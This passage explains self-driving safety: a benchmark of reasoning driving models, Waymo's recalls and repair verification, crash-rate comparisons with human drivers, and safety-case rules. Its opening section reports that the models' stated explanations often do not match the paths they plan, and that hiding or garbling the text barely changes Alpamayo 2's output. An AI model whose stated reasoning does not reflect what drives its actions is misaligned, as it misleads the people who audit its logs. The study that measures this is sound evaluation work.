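The second dataset, KITScenes LongTail, tests whether a model's path matches its stated reasoning. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,000 scenarios, which were collected over two years and include road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather and fast overtaking. Each scenario has six camera views, an instruction such as "overtake the truck", and several reference paths. A path scores up to 10 if it is close to the expert's, up to 7 if it follows the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, up to 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the instruction, and 0 if it leads to a crash.

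The researchers asked ten models to explain what they would do and then give a path. A classifier extracted the steering and acceleration from each explanation and compared them with the path. In 50 to 97 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, at least one stated action didn't match. For example, the explanation might describe slowing down and steering left round a closure, while the path goes straight on at the same speed. This measure is strict because one mismatch counts against the whole scenario. Between 50 and 77 per cent of individual actions matched.

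The models' stated actions were usually better than their planned paths. When the researchers ignored each model's path and used a simple model of vehicle motion to carry out its stated actions, eight of the ten models scored higher. The scores of the two best planners, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, fell by almost 0.4 points. Part of that fall may come from converting actions into paths, because even the human expert's actions scored only 5.9 out of 10 after the same conversion.

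Alpamayo 2 had the highest score, 5.1, but its explanation fully matched its path in only 14 per cent of scenarios. NVIDIA had trained the first Alpamayo with a reward for consistency between the two and reported a 37 per cent improvement, by a different measure. When Wagner and colleagues hid the explanation from Alpamayo 2's decoder, the model's score barely changed. When they made the explanations nonsensical, the paths were still mostly sensible. The decoder seems to rely on the images and make little use of the text.

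Three of the four driving models that reason scored higher than all three older, conventional systems, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored lower than two of them.

Both datasets compare single paths with recordings, so they don't test how a model handles the results of its own choices. Together, their results suggest that explanations are useful in training but add little while the car is driving. If a car with a model that generates explanations hits a towed pickup, and its log contains the sentence "the pickup will follow the tow truck", investigators can't conclude from that sentence that the model used this prediction to choose its path.

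### One network or separate parts

Developers of end-to-end systems expect a network trained on enough varied driving to handle situations that nobody listed. They also argue that hand-designed stages lose information and contain assumptions that can prove false. The crashes in Tempe and Phoenix support this argument. In Tempe, Uber's engineers had written a rule that discarded a pedestrian's tracking history when the system reclassified her. In Phoenix, the collisions could have been caused by an assumption that vehicles travel in the direction they face. But a network can learn that assumption from data just as easily, and then there is no line of code where engineers can find it.

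Defenders of modular systems value modules whose outputs people and other software can check, such as the labels and predicted paths that investigators used to trace the Tempe crash. These records also make the faults of modular systems easier to find and describe, so public comparisons are unfair to them.

The main dispute is over how far training on other situations can make up for a missing one. Benchmarks so far suggest that broad training helps but doesn't replace examples of the situation itself. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to 20 per cent of their training clips, the score fell from 73.1 to 68.1, although the model also had fewer clips in total. A version trained on a different collection of mostly ordinary driving scored 52.6 on their difficult clips, compared with 65.0 for one trained on similar clips, though different cameras may explain part of that gap. In the earlier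 tests on rebuilt work zones, planners with written rules beat purely learned ones.

Waymo has the strongest record on real roads. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports the company's own comparison, in which its cars had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories (airbag deployments, injuries and serious injuries) over more than 170 million driverless miles to the end of 2025. This doesn't show that separate modules are better than a single network, because Waymo's system is a hybrid and its foundation model can be trained end to end. The record also depends on lidar, detailed maps, remote staff and the choice of roads.

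Waymo told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they didn't meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that use the end-to-end approach. Waymo hasn't published the results behind its claim, so outsiders can't tell whether those systems failed because of their design or because of how Waymo built them.

There is much less road evidence for end-to-end driving. NVIDIA's test in city traffic shows that a reasoning model can run fast enough in a real car, but a successful demonstration provides almost no evidence about crashes that happen once in a million miles. Miles driven with a supervisor at the wheel are not enough either, because the supervisor prevents some of the crashes that would reveal how the system fails. The end-to-end companies would need a long driverless record, with crash counts that outsiders can check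 and enough detail about roads and remote help to compare it with Waymo's.

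## Repairing a failure and checking that the repair holds

When testing and the car's own safeguards both miss a fault, the company has to repair it in a fleet that is already carrying passengers. Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. After three of them, its cars kept doing what the recall was meant to prevent, or something very similar.

### From an event to a repair

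One of the November 2026 recalls is a simple example. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies. Repairing a fault like this takes eight steps.

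1. Detect the event. A collision sets off the car's own crash detection. A car that breaks a traffic rule without touching anything sends no such signal, so engineers also have to search the logs for broken rules and follow up complaints, police citations and other people's videos.
2. Judge the severity by what could have happened. The car hit a vehicle, but officers were standing in the same intersection.
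3. Restrict operations until the cause is known. Police direct traffic outside stadiums on known dates, so the company can route its cars round those streets. It can't predict where an officer will take over after a crash.
4. Find the cause. The logs should show whether the software dropped the officer's signal from memory once the officer was out of view, or kept it and let the clear intersection override it.
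5. Change the software. One possible change keeps the car stopped until the officer gives a new signal. It needs a second rule for an officer who has left, or the car will wait forever.
6. Test the change, and look for new faults. Engineers replay the original log and then vary it, for instance by hiding the officer for one second or for twenty. They also rerun scenes that the old software handled well, which is known as regression testing, because a change can spoil those.
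7. Release the new version in stages, starting with a small part of the fleet.
8. Monitor the repaired cars. Engineers need to count how often the cars meet the situation as well as how often they fail in it.

Waymo began sending out its update for hand signals in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. It began sending out its update for the Phoenix collisions nine days after they happened.

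At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee can restrict the cars or order a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. A Safety Board decides whether to issue a recall, sometimes after every car has the new software.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage a bad update can do, but it reveals only frequent faults. If 200 cars get the new version first and each drives 150 miles a day, they cover 30,000 miles a day. A new fault that appears once in 100,000 miles has a 95 per cent chance of showing up within ten days. One that appears once in 10 million miles would take eleven months on average to show up, so it will almost certainly reach the whole fleet unnoticed. A slow release also leaves the old fault on the road for longer.

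### Changing the behaviour or narrowing the limits

A company can reduce failures in two ways, which correspond to the two factors in this equation:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × share of encounters that go wrong.

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) reduces the number of encounters. Changing the software reduces the share that go wrong.

Suppose a fleet meets a flooded road once every million miles and drives into the water half the time, which makes one failure every 2 million miles. If the company keeps its cars away from 90 per cent of the floods, failures drop to one every 20 million miles. If it instead changes the software so that the cars drive into the water only 5 per cent of the time, failures also drop to one every 20 million miles.

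A company can close a road to its cars within hours, with little risk of creating a new driving fault. But it loses the rides there, and a car that still encounters a flood is as likely to drive into it as before. New software takes weeks and can introduce faults, but it applies wherever the car drives. Closing roads, which narrows the cars' operational design domain (ODD), also makes a later repair harder to check, because the cars no longer encounter the situation that would test it.

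Companies therefore often restrict their cars' operation first and change the software afterwards. But they may lift the restriction before they have good evidence that the new software works, or the restriction may have gaps.

### Flooded roads: a restriction with gaps

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road during extreme weather. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed the car, which drove in. Nobody was hurt, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). In its filing, Waymo gave the road's speed limit as 40 mph and described the car's speed only as "reduced". Some reports have mistaken the speed limit for the car's speed.

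A self-driving car should slow down for a puddle. Its sensors mostly detect the surface of the water and not the road beneath it, so depth is hard to judge, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would risk being hit from behind.

Waymo narrowed the ODD on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from driving when and where flooding was more likely on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. On 11 May, NHTSA recorded in its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the full remedy was still under development, and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

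The interim limits did not keep all the cars out of floodwater. In May Waymo paused its service in Atlanta and in Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The limits were aimed at faster roads, so the cars may have entered the water on slower streets. Some streets may also have flooded where the weather controls gave no warning. Pausing service across a whole city prevents both problems, but it also stops all rides there.

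It is unclear whether a final remedy followed. CBS News and Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* both looked back at the flooding in November 2026, and neither mentioned one. Even a long record without further incidents would be weak evidence about the software, because the limits are meant to prevent the encounters that would test it.

### Freeway construction zones: a repair, a return and a second pause

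Waymo restricted its freeway driving after the April incidents in Phoenix, in which six cars passed signs for closed ramps. It lifted the restriction after improving how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that it sped up despite warning signs, lights and police ahead. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

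In its recall filing, Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both.

A planner that adds up penalties could wrongly enter a coned-off lane if it assigns a penalty of 30 to doing so and 40 to staying next to a lorry that is drifting out of its lane. Raising the penalty for the coned-off lane to 60 corrects that choice. But if a ladder is lying in the road and hitting it carries a penalty of 50, a car that would previously have swerved into an empty closed lane may now hit the ladder. Regression tests are supposed to find such side effects. The higher penalty also makes no difference if the car hasn't recognised that the lane is closed, because then the penalty doesn't apply.

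Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The new software recognised construction zones better and gave them higher priority. If the car detected that it might already be in one, it slowed down. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car inside a construction zone.

Remote staff can help more effectively when the car slows down. The journalist Andrew Hawkins explained in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways* (2026) that delay is a serious problem for them when a car is travelling at 70 mph. At that speed, the car covers 156 metres in the five seconds an agent might need to connect, almost three times as far as at 25 mph.

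In a version of its recall report filed on 17 June, Waymo promised to revise the report once it had deployed a remedy. In the 2 July version, it reported that it had begun updating the cars on 16 June, begun returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The cars had been off the freeways for just over five weeks.

Waymo next reported closed-lane incidents that began in October. There were eight by 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In another, on I-280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (a "traffic break"). SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates this to 6 November. AutoSpies adds that the car briefly used the shoulder.

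On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's driverless permits for both commercial service and testing. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. It will lift the order only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

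Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can continue to gather evidence for the DMV. For that evidence to be meaningful, Waymo would have to count it as a failure each time a specialist stopped a car from entering a closed lane.

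On 19 November Waymo filed one recall for closed freeway lanes and another for hand signals. Both cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Hawkins told KJZZ that Waymo had already sent an update for the freeway problems. But The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that only the hand-signal update was complete, and that Waymo said it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes.

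The June recall covered construction zones, while the November one covers closed lanes in general. Waymo may have described the fault too narrowly the first time and repaired only part of it, or it may have described the fault correctly but failed to make the new software reliable enough. Waymo has not published enough to tell which.

Waymo attributes the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances, while the DMV calls the incursions "recurring". Both descriptions could be accurate. Waymo's cars entered a closed lane about twice a week during those six weeks, but if they passed 10,000 closures in that time, they did so at only about one in 900.

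### School buses: violations after the remedy

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the school-bus fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If a car was blocking a bus that was about to move, the feature made the car drive on. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

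The feature had caused no such trouble before the release. The failure came from combining it with the new prediction method, which may well have been better on average. A test that measured only the accuracy of the method's forecasts could easily have missed the failure, because a wrong forecast about the bus while the car was waiting was enough to cause it.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on too early. Engineers identified the fault in October while studying a rise in such events. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee ordered a hotfix, which reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. There were no collisions, but Waymo linked 12 police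 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The last came nine days after the rollout began.

After the hotfix, the software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to Waymo, the repair prevents the wrong response and leaves the new prediction method in place. It therefore works regardless of why the software registers that the car is blocking the bus, but only if the car detects that the bus's signals are active.

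The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, when children use the buses. Waymo refused and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

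On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was loading students. The bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. It was Waymo's 20th citation there that school year. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, and schools in Atlanta had counted nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

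Several of these incidents probably had causes that the hotfix didn't address. Austin reported 19 incidents up to 20 November, while Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault. Atlanta's count starts three months before the August release. The Austin case in which a remote agent's wrong answer sent a car past a stopped bus happened on 12 January, after the hotfix, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The agent had told the car that the bus's signals weren't active, so a rule for responding to active signals couldn't have helped. Five other vehicles also passed that bus. The NTSB is still investigating the incident.

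On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy works. It found that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the software update. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises NHTSA's filing RQ26006 and notes that the total number of incidents is hidden. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

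Most of the incidents happened after the remedy date, so the hotfix didn't end the problem. But the period after that date was also much longer, so the incidents may still have become less frequent. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months when the faulty release was widely in use and 30 in the eight school months after the hotfix, the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to fewer than 4. Outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell without knowing the total number of incidents and their dates.

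The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but it does not prove that the violations stopped, because police can cite a car only if a camera or an officer catches it, and schools were closed for part of that time. Of the 32 violations that Austin and Atlanta had recorded by late January, only about seven came after the remedy. The majority that NHTSA reported must therefore include many incidents that happened later or that neither district had recorded by then. Waymo could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encountered each month and how many they passed illegally.

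### How many safe encounters show that a repair works

Let p be the share of encounters in which a repaired car still fails. As with test miles, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is about e^(−np), or 5 per cent if np is 3. A fleet that has gone through n encounters without a failure can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that

p < 3/n.

Counting encounters with a single situation is much more useful for checking a repair than counting miles, because most miles contain no school bus.

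The encounter rates in the table are assumptions. Waymo has spoken of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", and the table uses 3,000 in a five-day school week. For pickups towed like the one in Phoenix, it uses one encounter every 10 million miles, or 20 a year for a fleet assumed to drive 50 million miles a quarter.

| Encounters without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed for school buses | Time needed for badly towed pickups |
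|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | Less than a day | 1.5 years |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Half a school day | 15 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 week | 150 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 weeks | 1,500 years |

The limit has to be compared with the failure rate before the repair. Waymo's 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or 21,000 encounters at the assumed rate, so roughly one encounter in 1,750 led to a citation. If the hotfix had done nothing, the chance of no citations in the next two weeks would have been about 3 per cent. Two weeks without a citation would therefore have been good evidence of some improvement. To show that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, Waymo would have needed about 52,500 encounters without a citation, or more than 17 weeks.

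The citation on 1 December counts as one failure in the two weeks, which raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. For 6,000 encounters, that is one in about 1,270, which is higher than the old rate. On these numbers, Waymo could not have ruled out by early December that the hotfix had made no difference. The real evidence was probably even weaker, since the two weeks included the Thanksgiving holiday and Waymo's "encounters" may include moving buses.

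Engineers need to keep two counts, one of failures from the repaired fault and one of all illegal passes. They can use the first to check a line of code, but they need the second to decide whether cars should drive near school buses. If the 1 December violation had a different cause, it belongs only in the second count.

The 3/n limit holds only if the monitoring catches every failure, the encounters are independent and the conditions stay the same. A car that passes the same bus at the same stop every morning provides less evidence than the same number of independent encounters would. The count restarts, at least in part, after any software release that could affect the behaviour.

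Badly towed pickups are too rare for this test. Waymo's cars drove about 260 million miles between the Phoenix repair and June 2026, and at the assumed rate they would have met 26 such tows. Even if they passed all 26 safely, the failure rate could be as high as one in nine. The assumed rate is based on a single tow in the first 7 to 10 million miles, so the true number of encounters could be several times higher or lower.

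Engineers therefore have to check that repair mainly in simulation. They can run 3,000 simulated tows in less than a day, varying the angle, speed and lane position. If the car passes them all, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 for its failure rate, but only for that mix of simulated tows. Repeating one identical tow 3,000 times counts as only one test. The simulator also has to keep the pickup at its angle instead of letting it swing into line with the tow truck.

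To check the tests, engineers should run the old software through the same 3,000 simulated tows, and it should fail in many of them. If it passes, the tests don't reproduce the fault, and the new software's success in them is no evidence of a repair. A few dozen runs on a closed track, with a real tow truck and a pickup with its wheels turned, can then show whether the simulated sensor data and motion are realistic.

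Ordinary tows can also provide some evidence from the road. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter and meets a vehicle under tow once every 5,000 miles would meet about 110 a day. Almost all of these follow straight behind the tow truck and pose no danger, but engineers can still compare each forecast with the path the towed vehicle took. If the errors grow after a new release, something in the prediction of towed vehicles has changed, and the engineers can investigate before a car meets another pickup being towed at an angle.

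## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Even when every repair to a self-driving fleet works, the cars still have faults that nobody has found, and usually a few known ones that engineers are working on. Someone has to decide whether the fleet may carry passengers in the meantime. A regulator judging Waymo in November 2026 had to consider that its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but had also made mistakes that few attentive people would make, hitting a pickup that was plainly in the way and driving between cones into closed freeway lanes.

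### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison covers its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the company estimates that average human drivers would have had 3.77 on the same streets. That is 82 per cent fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. The reduction was 93 per cent for crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent for those that injured cyclists. In September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal".

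Waymo counts its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from police records. It raises the human injury count to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, most recently Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

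The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit backed by the insurance industry (The Drive, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers*), made its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, began with 1,692 reports that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred while a human was driving, leaving 736.

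Companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers would ignore, so three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash if at least two of them answered "yes" or "maybe". Only 159 crashes met this standard, and 64 of them involved driverless Waymo cars.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. For crashes with an injury or death, Waymo's rate was 81 per cent lower.

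The two comparisons agree closely on injuries despite large differences in method, which makes the result more credible. Their underlying rates are very different. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's figure for human drivers. In San Francisco, the two human rates are 1.27 and 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and its focus on dense city streets probably explains much of the rest. Waymo's rate for its own cars is also more than twice the rate in the IIHS study, because the company counts every alleged injury.

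The result is less stable for single cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's method gives a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes, while the IIHS figures work out at 76 per cent. The IIHS reduction for crashes of all severities there was only 35 per cent. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests this may reflect inconsistent police reporting. In Austin, Waymo's cars did slightly worse than human drivers, but that result is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, a distance given by Collision Repair Mag.

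### Who caused the serious crashes

Neither comparison accounts for fault, but Understanding AI's review of 78 crashes provides some evidence about it. The review covers every crash between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo car and in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. In 24 more, another road user hit a stopped or moving Waymo in some other way. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and four had mixed or unclear causes.

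One of those four happened near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph, under the 25 mph limit, braked to 6 mph before it hit a child. Waymo claims a human could not have slowed as much. But it was drop-off time, and the limit fell to 15 mph about 12 metres away, so a careful driver might already have been going slower.

The reviewers concluded that Waymo's main weakness was stopping in the wrong place. A few of the rear-end crashes followed braking with no clear cause. In one, the car stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. The driver behind is usually legally at fault, but a car that brakes unpredictably still makes such crashes more likely. Waymo's own figures show its smallest advantage over human drivers in front-to-rear crashes. Its cars had 48 per cent fewer injury crashes of this type, compared with 96 per cent fewer at intersections.

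Waymo wrote the crash reports used in all three analyses, and both comparisons with human drivers depend on its mileage figures. The IIHS researchers and the journalists made their own judgements, but they based them on Waymo's descriptions, many of which were partly blacked out.

### What the averages leave out

Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which its car made contact, because police records don't list vehicles that weren't hit. The US 101 crash in which a pickup fell off the freeway therefore doesn't count against Waymo, since nothing hit its stopped car. The comparison also excludes cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

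The US 101 crash also happened on a freeway. Both comparisons exclude freeways because Waymo had driven on them so little. Their reassuring averages therefore don't cover the kind of driving involved in the incidents that led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

Even on ordinary streets, the comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers is imperfect. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more on slow streets, they should have fewer injuries for that reason alone. Darkness may bias the result the other way, since 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Human crash risk is higher at night, but researchers have lacked data on mileage by time of day, as Scanlon,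 Kusano and colleagues explain in *Do time of day and day of week matter*.

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by a similar amount, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

There are still too few deaths to tell whether Waymo's cars are involved in fatal crashes less often than human drivers. The human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six over their 271.3 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none apparently Waymo's fault. One was in Dallas in August, outside the areas and dates of Waymo's comparison. If only the other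 two count, Waymo's record looks better than the human rate, but a fleet with exactly the human rate would have two or fewer such crashes about 6 per cent of the time. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

These results also apply only to Waymo. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The IIHS study included 50 Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, but nobody outside Cruise could tell whether that was a lot for the distance driven.

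### The case for judging by total injuries

One view is that a fleet that injures fewer people than human drivers do should be on the road, because delaying it leads to more injuries. Waymo's estimate amounts to 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles. If average human drivers instead covered the fleet's 50 million miles a quarter, a three-month suspension would lead to about 155 more injury crashes. The people hurt in those crashes would never know that a robotaxi might have prevented their injuries, so they couldn't argue for keeping the fleet on the road.

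Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only marginally safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California supported Waymo's latest expansion in the state.

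The benefit depends on what the robotaxi replaces. Suppose 40 per cent of its miles are empty trips that a private car wouldn't make. Then 100 robotaxi miles replace only 60 human ones, and the three-month suspension would lead to about 80 additional injury crashes instead of 155. The benefit would shrink further if many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train.

The human average is also a low standard because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not by itself make a fleet "safe". A passenger who would otherwise have hired a sober taxi driver gains less safety than a comparison with the average suggests.

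### The case for removing every known defect

The opposing view is that a company must fix every defect it knows about, however safe its cars are on average. Regulators already treat ordinary cars this way. Airbags save many lives, but carmakers still had to recall tens of millions of Takata's airbags because their inflators could explode.

One argument against judging risk by the average is that it ignores who bears the risk. A fleet could prevent hundreds of injuries among adults in cars but cause a few more among children getting off school buses, who didn't choose the service and may never use it. On average this is a clear gain, but a parent could reasonably object to the company putting their child at greater risk to make other people safer.

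A crash record can also understate the risk from faults shared by a whole fleet. Suppose that once in 50 years, on average, a hidden fault causes 1,000 injury crashes in a single day. That adds 20 injury crashes a year to the true average. But the fleet has a 90 per cent chance of going five years without such a day, and until one happens, the record will include none of those crashes.

Finally, if only the average mattered, a company whose cars were 82 per cent better than human drivers could leave many faults in place and still pass, so it would have little reason to spend money on fixing rare ones.

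Taken literally, though, this standard would keep every fleet off the road. Waymo took six months to repair its fault with police hand signals. By the company's estimate, suspending the whole service for that long would have meant about 310 more injury crashes. A company also cannot show that a defect is completely gone, however many times its cars handle the situation correctly. In practice, someone has to set a tolerable failure rate for each defect and decide what the cars may do until they meet it.

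### A fleet that is safer overall and worse at school buses

The following example uses invented numbers of injury crashes over 100 million miles. The robotaxis have a fault around school buses that is known but not yet repaired.

| Where the crash happens | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| At stopped school buses | 2 | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 298 | 54 |
| Total | 300 | 60 |

The robotaxis have 80 per cent fewer injury crashes overall but three times as many at school buses. People who judge safety by total injuries would let them drive everywhere, while people who insist on removing known defects would keep them away from school buses until the repair works.

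Suppose the company takes its cars off the road whenever school buses are running, which removes 5 per cent of their miles, and human drivers make those trips instead. Crashes at buses fall from six to two, which protects four children. Crashes elsewhere, in which people are also injured, rise by 5 per cent of the difference between 298 and 54, or about 12. The two standards therefore lead to opposite decisions about the restriction.

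Now suppose the company can route its cars round the stops and lose only 0.5 per cent of their miles. Crashes at buses again fall by four, but crashes elsewhere rise by only about one. Both standards now favour the restriction, and with these numbers they do so as long as it removes less than about 1.6 per cent of the miles. If a child's injury at a bus stop counts for as much as five others, the limit rises to about 8 per cent.

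In practice, the decision therefore often depends on how precisely a company can avoid the danger. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving for about eight hours on school days, which would have removed a large share of its miles. Avoiding only certain streets at certain minutes would have removed far fewer, but Waymo would have needed to know where the buses were.

### Safety cases and "unreasonable risk"

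Most of the rules leave the developer to argue that the risk isn't "unreasonable", without specifying which of the two standards applies.

Developers usually make that argument in a safety case, a structured set of claims with the evidence for each. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle should cover. Developers have to work through long lists of hazards and explain how they dealt with each one or why it doesn't apply. The standard doesn't prescribe a crash rate or a particular road test.

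UL 4600 deals with unforeseen situations mainly by requiring developers to keep checking their claims after launch, although they can check only the claims they have thought to make. For example, a developer might claim that its software predicts the paths of towed vehicles to within half a metre. It would then measure the error each time one of its cars encounters a towed vehicle. If the error exceeds half a metre, the claim is false and the safety case needs revision, even if no car has hit anything.

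Waymo's safety case has "absence of unreasonable risk" as its top-level goal. The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and evaluates each new software release against them before deployment. It has published these criteria. It uses the comparison with average drivers as a check afterwards, not as its test of "safe enough".

Waymo tests collision avoidance by comparing its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, a much higher standard than the average driver. Such a driver would almost certainly have slowed for the towed pickup in Phoenix, so the software would have failed a test of that situation if one had existed. Outsiders can read Waymo's criteria but not the evidence behind a given release, so they have to trust the company's judgment.

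### American reporting and defect rules

The federal government doesn't approve a self-driving system before it goes on the road. NHTSA relies on crash reports and its power to order a recall when it finds a safety defect.

A defect can require a recall even if the car is no worse than a human driver on average. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles after the Phoenix crashes although nobody was hurt, and its overall crash rate did not excuse it. Federal law therefore comes close to requiring that every known defect be fixed. But it applies only once someone has recognised the defect, which usually happens after an unforeseen situation has caused trouble.

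The reporting order might reveal that trouble, but it covers crashes and not near misses or traffic violations. Since June 2025 it has also set a minimum level of property damage for reporting, closer to the level at which human drivers must call the police. Teoh and colleagues welcome this because it makes comparisons easier. But a company may no longer have to report a light scrape with an oddly towed vehicle, which may be the first sign of a fault that would be deadly at higher speed.

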